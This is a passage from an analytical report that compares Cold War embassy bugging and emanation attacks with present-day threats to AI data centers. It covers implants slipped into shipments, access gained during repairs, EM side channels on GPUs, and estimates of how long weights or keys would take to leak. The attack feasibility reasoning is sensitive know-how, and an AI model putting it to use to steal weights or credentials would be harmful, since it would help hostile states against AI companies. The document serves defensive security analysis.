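CBS had the main facts right when it broke the typewriter story in March 1985. It reported that a friendly government had warned the United States and that the Soviets had bugged about a dozen typewriters in Moscow (NSA counted thirteen there). It was less accurate about the duration, which it gave as at least one year and probably longer. It also described antennas in the embassy's walls, perhaps because its reporters had heard about the one in the chimney.

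Outside experts could only guess at how the implant worked. In April 1985 *Time* suggested that the Soviets gave each character an "electronic or magnetic signature". Maneki cited this to show that the press underestimated the device, but the guess was partly right, since the implant did read each key from the movement of magnets. In June *Discover* suggested that a microphone recorded the typewriter and a computer measured how long the ball took to reach each letter. NSA's engineers considered this a good idea, but the Soviets had not done it.

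This comparison suggests that early press reports can be trusted on whether an operation happened and roughly how large it was, but not on how it worked. The same caution applies to the 1987 newspaper report about the new embassy building, because its unnamed officials were describing a system that investigators did not yet understand.

### The delay before publication

Each delay in the table runs from the earliest known date of the operation or discovery to the first substantial account from an official, a participant or a leaked document. For the British operations, that account is Wright's alone, so a date in the table does not mean the operation has been confirmed.

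| Operation or discovery | Earliest date | Publication | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs teletype leak | 1943 | 2007, NSA article | 64 |
| Great Seal bug | 1945 | 1960, UN Security Council | 15 |
| ENGULF | 1956 | 1987, Wright's memoir | 31 |
| STOCKADE | 1960 | 1987, Wright's memoir | 27 |
| Antenna in Japan | 1962 | 2007, NSA article | 45 |
| Moscow Signal | About 1953 | 1979, Senate staff report | About 26 |
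| Typewriter implants | 1976 | 2012, Maneki's history | 36 |
| New Moscow embassy | 1979 | 1987, Senate committee report | 8 |
| NSA catalog | 2008 | 2013, leak | 5 |
| NSA collection against missions | By 2007 | 2013, leak | At least 6 |

The NSA took longest to publish discoveries that revealed weaknesses in American equipment. The United States disclosed Soviet operations sooner when it needed them to support an argument, as at the UN in 1960, or when Congress had to pay for the damage. Leaks made information public fastest, but they depend on one person deciding to break the law.

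The most detailed evidence on methods in these cases dates from 2010 or earlier, but the lack of newer examples is a poor guide to what states do now. If a government waited 30 years to disclose an operation that began in 2010, the public would not learn of it until 2040.

### The operations nobody knows about

An operation enters the public record only if somebody finds it, admits to it or leaks it, so the known cases are a poor sample of all operations.

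Implants are easier to discover than passive collection because they leave a device behind. Suppose states carried out 100 operations of each kind, and the public learned of 20 that used implants and one that used passive collection. People might conclude that implants were twenty times as common.

Even implants were hard to find. In the late 1950s, an American committee on hidden microphones told the National Security Council every three months that devices were becoming easier to hide than to detect. Boak said that Americans later found things that a dozen earlier inspections had missed. If each inspection had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a device, the chance of missing it twelve times would be

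0.8¹² ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percent. With a 5 percent chance per inspection, it would be about 54 percent. The inspections were not really independent, because a team that repeats an unsuitable method will keep missing the same device. Boak's remark still suggests that a clean inspection was weak evidence that a building was clean.

Four of the eight cases are mainly about Soviet or suspected Soviet operations, because American technicians found the devices and beams and the US government later published some of what they learned. The relevant Soviet files are closed. Bakatin gave the Americans plans of the new embassy's bugs, but those are not public either. The known Soviet operations are therefore mostly the ones that eventually failed, and nobody can calculate how often the others succeeded.

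Even less is public about China, and the allegations about the African Union's headquarters remain unproven. This lack of public evidence is no reason to assume either that China lacks these techniques or that it uses them as widely as the Soviet Union did.

### Whether agencies exaggerated the threat

NSA stood to gain from alarming people. Its reputation was at stake in the typewriter search, and a technician who took part said its standing on embassy security "changed radically" afterwards. On 17 September 1984, eight weeks after the discovery, President Reagan signed a directive that made NSA's director responsible for the security of government telecommunications and information systems. Maneki wrote that the discovery helped push through stalled plans like this one.

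Boak openly told his class that NSA had used "threats, pleas, 'proofs' and persuasion" to make other agencies buy shielded rooms. In the sequel, he recommended using a study of 167 battles to persuade customers to spend money on communications security. In those battles, forces that achieved surprise inflicted an average of 14.5 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.7 for forces that did not. He then admitted that the comparison was flawed, because the study's author thought deception worked better than secrecy.

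But when Boak summed up the danger from emanations for his own colleagues, he told them to be "neither panicked nor complacent". He thought only a few American installations were probably under attack, and that an opponent had cheaper ways to get the same information, such as stealing keys, recruiting insiders or listening to unencrypted messages. He expected emanations to become a greater threat as those other weaknesses disappeared.

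The Vietnam War offered a partial test of this view. By late 1966 only about half of the American reconnaissance drones sent over North Vietnam were coming back. Investigators traced the problem to a voice link that carried the flight plans under a weak code. When the military replaced the code with KW-26 cipher machines, losses fell sharply from the next day. When losses rose again a few months later, the investigators blamed the aircraft's call signs. Across all the operations they examined, insecure communications were the main source of enemy foreknowledge about two-thirds of the time. Boak's examples involved weak codes, unencrypted warnings and predictable call signs, not emanations.

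Other agencies had reasons to play the danger down. The State Department hid the Moscow beams from its own staff for years, and its officials were accountable for the new embassy. The leaked documents are also evidence that NSA did not invent the threat, since they show it spending its own money on radars and screen implants to use against others. NSA seems to have pushed its remedies hard and had little evidence of actual losses, but there is no sign that it made up an attack.

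### Grading the eight cases

We grade a case as strong if investigators examined the device or demonstrated the leak, and more than one organization supports the account. A case is moderate if documents or measurements establish the activity but leave its purpose or results uncertain, and weak if it depends mainly on one person's word.

| Case | Grade | Best evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
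| Great Seal bug | Strong | FBI laboratory report on the device | What the Soviets heard |
| Typewriter implants | Strong | Sixteen recovered devices | What the Soviets read; most technical details come from NSA |
| Bell Labs teletype leak | Strong | CIA's rediscovery in 1951 and many later tests | The Varick Street figures, known from later retellings |
| New Moscow embassy | Strong for the bugs, moderate for collecting emanations | Devices in the structure and the KGB's handover of plans | Technical details from unnamed officials |
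| NSA collection against missions | Moderate | Internal list and presentations from a known leaker | How much NSA obtained by each method |
| NSA catalog | Moderate | Product descriptions, one matched by code leaked in 2016 | Where and how often NSA used the devices |
| Antennas and beams around US posts | Moderate | Years of measurements in Moscow | The purpose of the beams and the grid; who hid the antenna in Japan |
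| ENGULF and STOCKADE | Moderate for ENGULF, weak for STOCKADE | Agee's earlier account of a similar attack in Montevideo | Wright is the only direct witness to either |

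## How close the collectors had to get and what that means for AI data centers

The table compares how close the collectors came in each case, what they touched and how others found out. The British operations have two rows, and the antennas and beams around US posts have three.

| Case | Distance | Who touched what | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs test, 1943 | 80 feet (24 m) | Nobody touched the target | About an hour | Bell Labs was testing its own product |
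| Great Seal bug, 1945 | Unknown; 75 feet (23 m) in an FBI test | Soviet intelligence hid it in a gift | 7 years | Overheard radio signals, then a search with the beam on |
| ENGULF, 1956 | Microphone in the room, listeners on the telephone line | A British team altered a telephone | Months | Memoir |
| STOCKADE, 1960 | On the cable near the embassy | A British team tapped the cable outside | About 3 years | Memoir |
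| Antenna in Japan, 1962 | About 100 feet (30 m) | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Unknown | Routine inspection |
| Grid in the Moscow embassy, found 1964 | Above or beside the communications area | Soviet builders, probably | Perhaps 10 years | Defector's tip, then a search |
| Moscow Signal, from about 1953 | Across the street | No known implant | About 26 years | American radio measurements |
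| Typewriter implants, 1976 | Antenna in the same building, later perhaps a post nearby | Soviet intelligence, probably in customs | Up to 8 years | Ally's warning, then X-rays |
| New Moscow embassy, 1979 | Inside the walls and columns | Soviet builders | 6 years of construction | Defector's warning, then inspections |
| NSA catalog, 2008 | 50 feet (15 m) for the beacon | NSA, in some cases in transit | Unknown | Leak |
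| NSA against missions, by 2007 | Not stated | NSA, for at least 21 of 50 entries | At least 3 years | Leak |

Radio collection worked at short range. The longest distance on record in these operations is roughly 125 metres, from the Dutch attic to the bugged desk in the Soviet embassy in The Hague. Collecting at that distance took two antennas 2 metres square. NSA gave longer ranges, half a mile by radio and a mile along a wire, but did not connect them with any known attack. Collectors who worked from farther away may have gone unnoticed.

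Routine checks found the antenna in Japan and apparently the Moscow beam, but none of the implants in the table. The implants were discovered because a defector talked, an ally gave a warning, a radio operator overheard voices, or somebody leaked documents. An AI company would get few such tips on its own and would depend on its government to pass them on.

### Shipments, builders, repairs and neighbours

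None of these operations targeted an AI company, so they are only indirect evidence of where one might be exposed. Still, most forms of access in the table have a counterpart at an AI data center.

The KGB gained access to the embassy's typewriters in transit, and AI companies receive far larger shipments. In June 2025 Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia GB200 processors to the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Each rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and holds 72 processors and more than 5,000 copper cables. NSA brought eleven tons of equipment home from Moscow, about the weight of seven racks, and about 25 people took two months to find the first implant in it. A one-gigawatt data center might hold 6,000 racks, which a team that size would need about 140 years to search at the same pace.

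Modern inspectors would have one advantage over NSA's team. The racks are nearly identical, so a computer could compare their X-rays automatically. The comparison would reveal a change to a few racks, but not one an attacker had made to all of them at the factory.

AI companies also rely on other firms to build their data centers. The American developer Crusoe builds the Abilene site and Oracle operates it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. No public evidence suggests that anyone has tampered with the site. The UAE is a US partner, unlike the Soviet Union, but the NSA's list of targeted missions shows that friendly governments also spy on each other.

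Repairs give outsiders another way in. MI5 reached the telephone in the Egyptian embassy with the help of the Post Office, whose engineers had an ordinary reason to visit. Technicians constantly have such a reason to visit a large cluster. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of 16,384 graphics processors had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and it attributed about 78 percent of them to hardware. That is about six hardware faults a day, many of which require someone to bring in a new part.

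Neighbouring land is less useful to an attacker at a large data center than it was in Moscow or Japan. Stargate UAE is on a planned campus of 10 square miles (26 km²). If the campus were square, a receiver at the fence would be about 2.5 km from the center. In free space, a signal at that distance is about 170,000 times weaker than at 6 metres. A building near the fence would be much easier to reach. So would a company's offices, which are often in cities, with other tenants upstairs and a public street outside.

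A host country also controls customs and utilities. According to Maneki, the deputy chief of the US embassy's communications center in Moscow told NSA historians that every embassy depended on its host for water, electricity and heat, and that the Soviets sometimes shut them off. An outage can give the host's technicians a reason to come in. A data center depends on its power supply even more than an embassy does. It also lacks the protection of diplomatic cargo status, which NSA could use to ship crates to the embassy without customs officials being allowed to open them.

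The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, the best-known public study of how to protect the weights of the most advanced AI models. Its analysis of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for such operations on their own soil.

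Some conditions of the old cases do not apply to AI data centers. The United States had to keep an embassy in Moscow, but an AI company can choose where to keep its most valuable weights. It can also choose its builders and watch them, at least in a friendly country. The old targets were slow machines that handled one character at a time, and a collector who captured a few hundred characters had something to read, whereas such a small piece of a model is useless.

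### How long it would take to copy a trillion parameters

Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters and the company stores each one in 8 bits. The weights then take up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. A link that carries R bits a second needs

t = 8 × 10¹² / R

seconds to send them. A typist who strikes five keys a second gives a Gunman-style implant, with its four-bit codes, 20 bits a second to send. The table compares this rate with faster ones and adds the time for a 256-bit encryption key.

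| Link | Bits per second | All the weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter implant, at typing speed | 20 | About 12,700 years | 13 seconds |
| Typewriter implant sending nonstop at an assumed burst speed | 10,000 | About 25 years | 0.03 seconds |
| One bit per hertz over CTX4000's 45 MHz | 45 million | About 49 hours | 6 microseconds |
| One bit per hertz over PHOTOANGLO's 450 MHz | 450 million | About 5 hours | Under 1 microsecond |

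One bit per hertz is a reasonable assumption for a good radio link. Shannon's formula for the highest error-free rate is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. At a ratio of 1, the formula gives exactly one bit per hertz. A 2-watt beam might achieve a ratio of about 3 from 30 metres away through walls, which would allow up to 90 million bits a second in theory.

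Getting the weights onto the link is harder. The 49-hour figure applies only if an implant sits on a line that carries the weights and can pass them on at the right speed. One lane of PCIe 5.0, which connects a processor to the rest of its server, carries about 32 billion bits a second. If a server loads the model onto eight processors with 16 lanes each, each of the 128 lanes carries 62.5 billion bits in about two seconds. At 45 million bits a second, a simple retro-reflector on one lane could return only about 90 million bits in that time, even if it could keep up with the signal. That is 0.14 percent of the lane's share and about 0.001 percent of the model.

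An implant with 8 gigabytes of memory could record everything on that lane and send it out slowly. But it would need a power supply and fast electronics, so it would resemble the NSA's FIREWALK network implant more than the $30 device in a monitor cable. The attacker would also need one on each of the 128 lanes.

A storage network would be a better place for an implant. During training, a company regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Whole copies may therefore pass along the same cables repeatedly, and an implant could collect a different part each time. If the company encrypts this traffic, the implant gets nothing useful without the key.

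An implant with its own radio would also bypass one of the defenses RAND recommends, a physical limit on the bandwidth between the devices that hold the weights and the outside world. The limit slows a thief who uses the network connection but doesn't affect a separate radio link.

### Keys, passwords and screens

A close-access team would probably get more from keys, passwords and screens than from the weights. This is an inference from data volumes and states' past targets, since no public case shows a state doing this to an AI company. RAND reached a similar view of emanations. It reports that many people consider side channels (physical signals or other indirect traces of a computation) too slow to leak something as large as the full weights. But a side channel could reveal a key that decrypts the weights or a credential that gives access to them.

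Even the old Soviet implant would have helped with passwords. It divided the 88 characters on a typewriter ball among 16 codes, or about 5.5 characters per code on average. If someone typed a random 16-character password, the codes would leave about

5.5¹⁶ ≈ 7 × 10¹¹

possibilities. An attacker with a stolen copy of the password's scrambled form could test a billion guesses a second and finish in about 12 minutes. A login page that locked the account after ten wrong guesses would stop the attack. NSA's SURLYSPAWN, which could tell every key apart, would have left nothing to guess.

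Passwords and keys do not always give access to the weights. Many companies also require a physical security token at login, and specialized hardware can use a key without revealing it. An attacker with a decryption key still needs a copy of the encrypted file, and a login may let someone use the model but not download it. The team on site would therefore need hackers working elsewhere to complete the theft.

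Screens could also reveal the methods a company uses to train its models, which are just as valuable. In *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published in 2025, the speaker said that such secrets can be as short as a couple of lines of code. Two 80-character lines take up 1,280 bits, which even a link carrying 20 bits per second could send in about a minute. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND reported that such insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They listed observable screens among the possible channels for leaks.

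For this kind of collection, a researcher's office may be a better target than the data center. Researchers read code and type passwords at their desks, where a collector on the next floor may be only a few metres away.

### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Two experiments published in 2026 show how far an attacker can be from an AI chip and still learn something about the model it runs. One recovered the layout of models from several metres away, while the other looked for individual weights at up to one metre.

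In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recovered an AI model's architecture (its layers and their settings) from the radio signals given off by the graphics card running it. The card reads and writes memory in a pattern that depends on the layers, and this pattern changes the strength of the signals. The team recorded these changes at about 5 GHz with an antenna that fitted in a backpack, and trained a neural network to identify the layers from them. Their imagined attacker poses as a maintenance worker and walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office.

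On five consumer graphics cards, the system identified the layers with about 98 percent accuracy and their settings with 94 percent. With one card, accuracy on layers was still about 87 percent at 5 metres but fell to 42 percent at 7 metres. The researchers put the working range at 6 metres. A concrete wall made little difference, and in a preliminary test with a dish antenna the system worked from more than 10 metres away.

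The attack worked best when the researchers trained the system on the same model of card as the target. When they trained it on one generation of cards and tested it on another, accuracy on layers averaged about 70 percent. A state could buy the right processor, but would first have to find out which one the company was using.

Weights were much harder to recover. Horvath and colleagues worked with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on an Nvidia RTX 4090. They first made a long list of possible values for one weight. For each value, they predicted how the chip's energy use would vary with inputs they knew, and then checked which prediction best matched the recorded signal. This is difficult because the chip adds up eight products before it stores the result:

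s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

The xᵢ are known inputs and the wᵢ are secret weights of 16 bits each. Guessing all eight weights together would mean searching 2¹²⁸ combinations. In the test at 100 cm through glass, the researchers assumed they already knew seven of the weights, which left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. They recorded 2 million traces, and the correct value ranked near the top. They got better results with half as many traces at 25 cm without the glass.

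If an attacker could hold the contribution of the other seven weights constant, they would need at most 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight. For a trillion weights in the same format, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ guesses, which would take a computer testing 10¹⁵ a second more than 500 years. Holding those contributions constant is also hard with language models, because the attacker cannot freely choose the numbers that enter the calculation. The researchers described the long-distance attack as not yet practical.

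An attacker would need to recover far fewer weights if a company had adapted a public model by changing only a small set of its parameters. That could matter to many businesses, but a leading AI company trains its own models from the start.

An attacker can recover more with a probe at the chip. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes how researchers placed a probe on a TPU, a Google AI chip, and recovered a model's architecture and layer details. They needed access to the device while it was running the model, and another device of the same kind for comparison. Someone with that much access to a data center could probably do more damage by installing an implant.

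A data center is also noisier than a laboratory. If all 72 processors in a rack radiated equally and independently, the other 71 together would be about 18.5 decibels stronger than the one an eavesdropper wanted. This masking is the old idea of running ten teletypewriters at once, and it can fail in the same way. One processor with a damaged shield could stand out, as the Justowriter did in NSA's test. Processors working in step on the same model could also produce similar signals that reinforce one another. Xiao and colleagues suggested using several antennas to separate the processors but left this for later work.

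### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND's study sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, from OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It scores the feasibility of 38 attack methods for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table gives RAND's scores for side channels and three other methods.

| Category | Roughly comparable to | Side channels | Bribes and cooperation | Supplied equipment and services | Social engineering |
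|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OC2 | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

OC4 covers standard operations by leading cyber powers, each of which can run more than 100 a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize above all others. OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of public research and access built up over decades.

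RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps had to follow. It assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security. Its side-channel category also includes attacks by software on a shared computer, which need no antenna. A score of 3 for side channels therefore does not mean that a top state has an even chance of reading a model's weights from outside. The experts disagreed more about side channels than about most other methods, and more about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones.

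The history suggests that some close-access operations belong in OC4. The KGB needed an advanced industry to build its typewriter implants, but a technician could install one in half an hour. NSA's 2010 list covered 25 sites in two cities, which looks more like routine work than a handful of top priorities. RAND notes that once a state has developed a capability, it can use it again at little extra cost. A $30 implant also needs a radar and a team to operate it, so it is cheap only for an agency that already has both.

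The study matches each category of attacker to a security level, from SL1 to SL5. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. Those measures include completely isolated networks and hardware that lets people use a model without giving them its weights.

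Several groups have since worked on the highest level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project by more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies and chip suppliers, to develop a standard for it. *Security Architecture*, part of the draft standard, calls for putting all the network hardware in rooms with radio shielding and filtered power, built to the US intelligence community's rules for secure facilities. *Open Questions*, another part of the draft, leaves open what level of emanation protection the rooms need and how to keep separate secure rooms from sharing power, cooling and fire-suppression systems, whose pipes and cables could carry signals out.

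Shielding would work well against the attacks in the experiments described above. A shield that weakens a signal by 60 decibels cuts its power to a millionth, which in free space shortens the range a thousandfold, from 6 metres to 6 millimetres. Horvath and colleagues also concluded that metal shielding would solve the problem of leakage at a distance, but thought it would be less effective against someone with a probe at the chip.

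Few commercial data centers have to meet such rules. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards rarely recommend adequate control of emanations except for classified work. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls for government funding to protect AI chips against side channels and to secure hardware supply chains. NIST, the US standards agency, has started to study the wider problem. Its July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), examines threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security, and a workshop agenda from NIST (2026) includes a talk on the SL5 standard.

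The requirements will be hard to live with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. The top two include shielded, isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. They think companies may need government help to achieve some of this.

### Cheaper attacks and the team in The Hague

The main objection to worrying about emanations is that a state can usually get what it wants more cheaply by tricking an employee into revealing a password, paying an insider or exploiting a flaw in the company's software. For the most capable attackers, RAND gave all three methods a score of 5 and side channels a 3. None of the three requires a van of antennas, and a hacker can work from home without risking arrest. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rated human intelligence as highly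 feasible for attackers of every level.

Tools for physical access have become cheaper too. In 2008 the NSA priced 50 of its COTTONMOUTH-I USB implants at $1,015,000, or $20,300 each. By 2024, according to RAND, a USB cable that gave an attacker full control of a computer cost $180, though the two products are not equivalent. An attacker who can persuade an employee to plug in such a cable has little need to collect faint radio signals.

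States still send teams. On 10 April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hire car at a hotel next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its boot held a computer, a battery, a mobile connection and equipment for attacking Wi-Fi networks, with an antenna hidden under a coat and pointed at the building. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer, in England. Dutch military intelligence, working with the British, stopped the operation on 13 April and put the men on a plane to Moscow. The Dutch government made the case public that October.

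The GRU team's equipment was for intercepting Wi-Fi, a signal that computers send deliberately, so the team was not collecting compromising emanations. It still had to bring a receiver close to the target, as the owners of the antenna in Japan apparently did in 1962. The team probably wanted login details, which are only a few hundred bits long.

A US indictment from October 2018 alleges that the GRU sent teams on site when remote hacking had failed to obtain passwords, or when the accounts it had broken into did not give enough access. In 2016, according to the indictment, officers travelled to Lausanne and broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel where a Canadian anti-doping official was staying. They took the official's login details, which the GRU then used to hack into the Canadian agency's network remotely.

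Hackers have since found a way to get close without travelling. In November 2024 the security company Volexity reported that a group linked to the same GRU unit had used a nearby laptop to connect to its target's Wi-Fi in 2022. The laptop belonged to an organization in a nearby building, which the group had hacked over the internet. The group thus avoided the risk of arrest that the team in The Hague had run. The method works for Wi-Fi because an ordinary laptop has the right radio, but a laptop is a poor receiver for faint emanations and cannot put an implant in a cable.

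Boak expected emanations to become a greater threat as other weaknesses disappeared, and the same reasoning applies to AI companies. As long as a remote attacker can reach the weights, few states will bother with radars or hidden antennas. Moving the weights to an isolated network removes that option and gives a determined state more reason to send a team or tamper with a shipment.

But isolation is rarely complete. RAND cites a report of 17 malware families that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years. Once malware is inside an isolated computer, it can also send data out by making the machine's parts radiate. Researchers have done this with a memory bus at 2.4 GHz and a disk cable at 6 GHz. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks with no intended link to the internet communicated with it by accident about 300 times a year.
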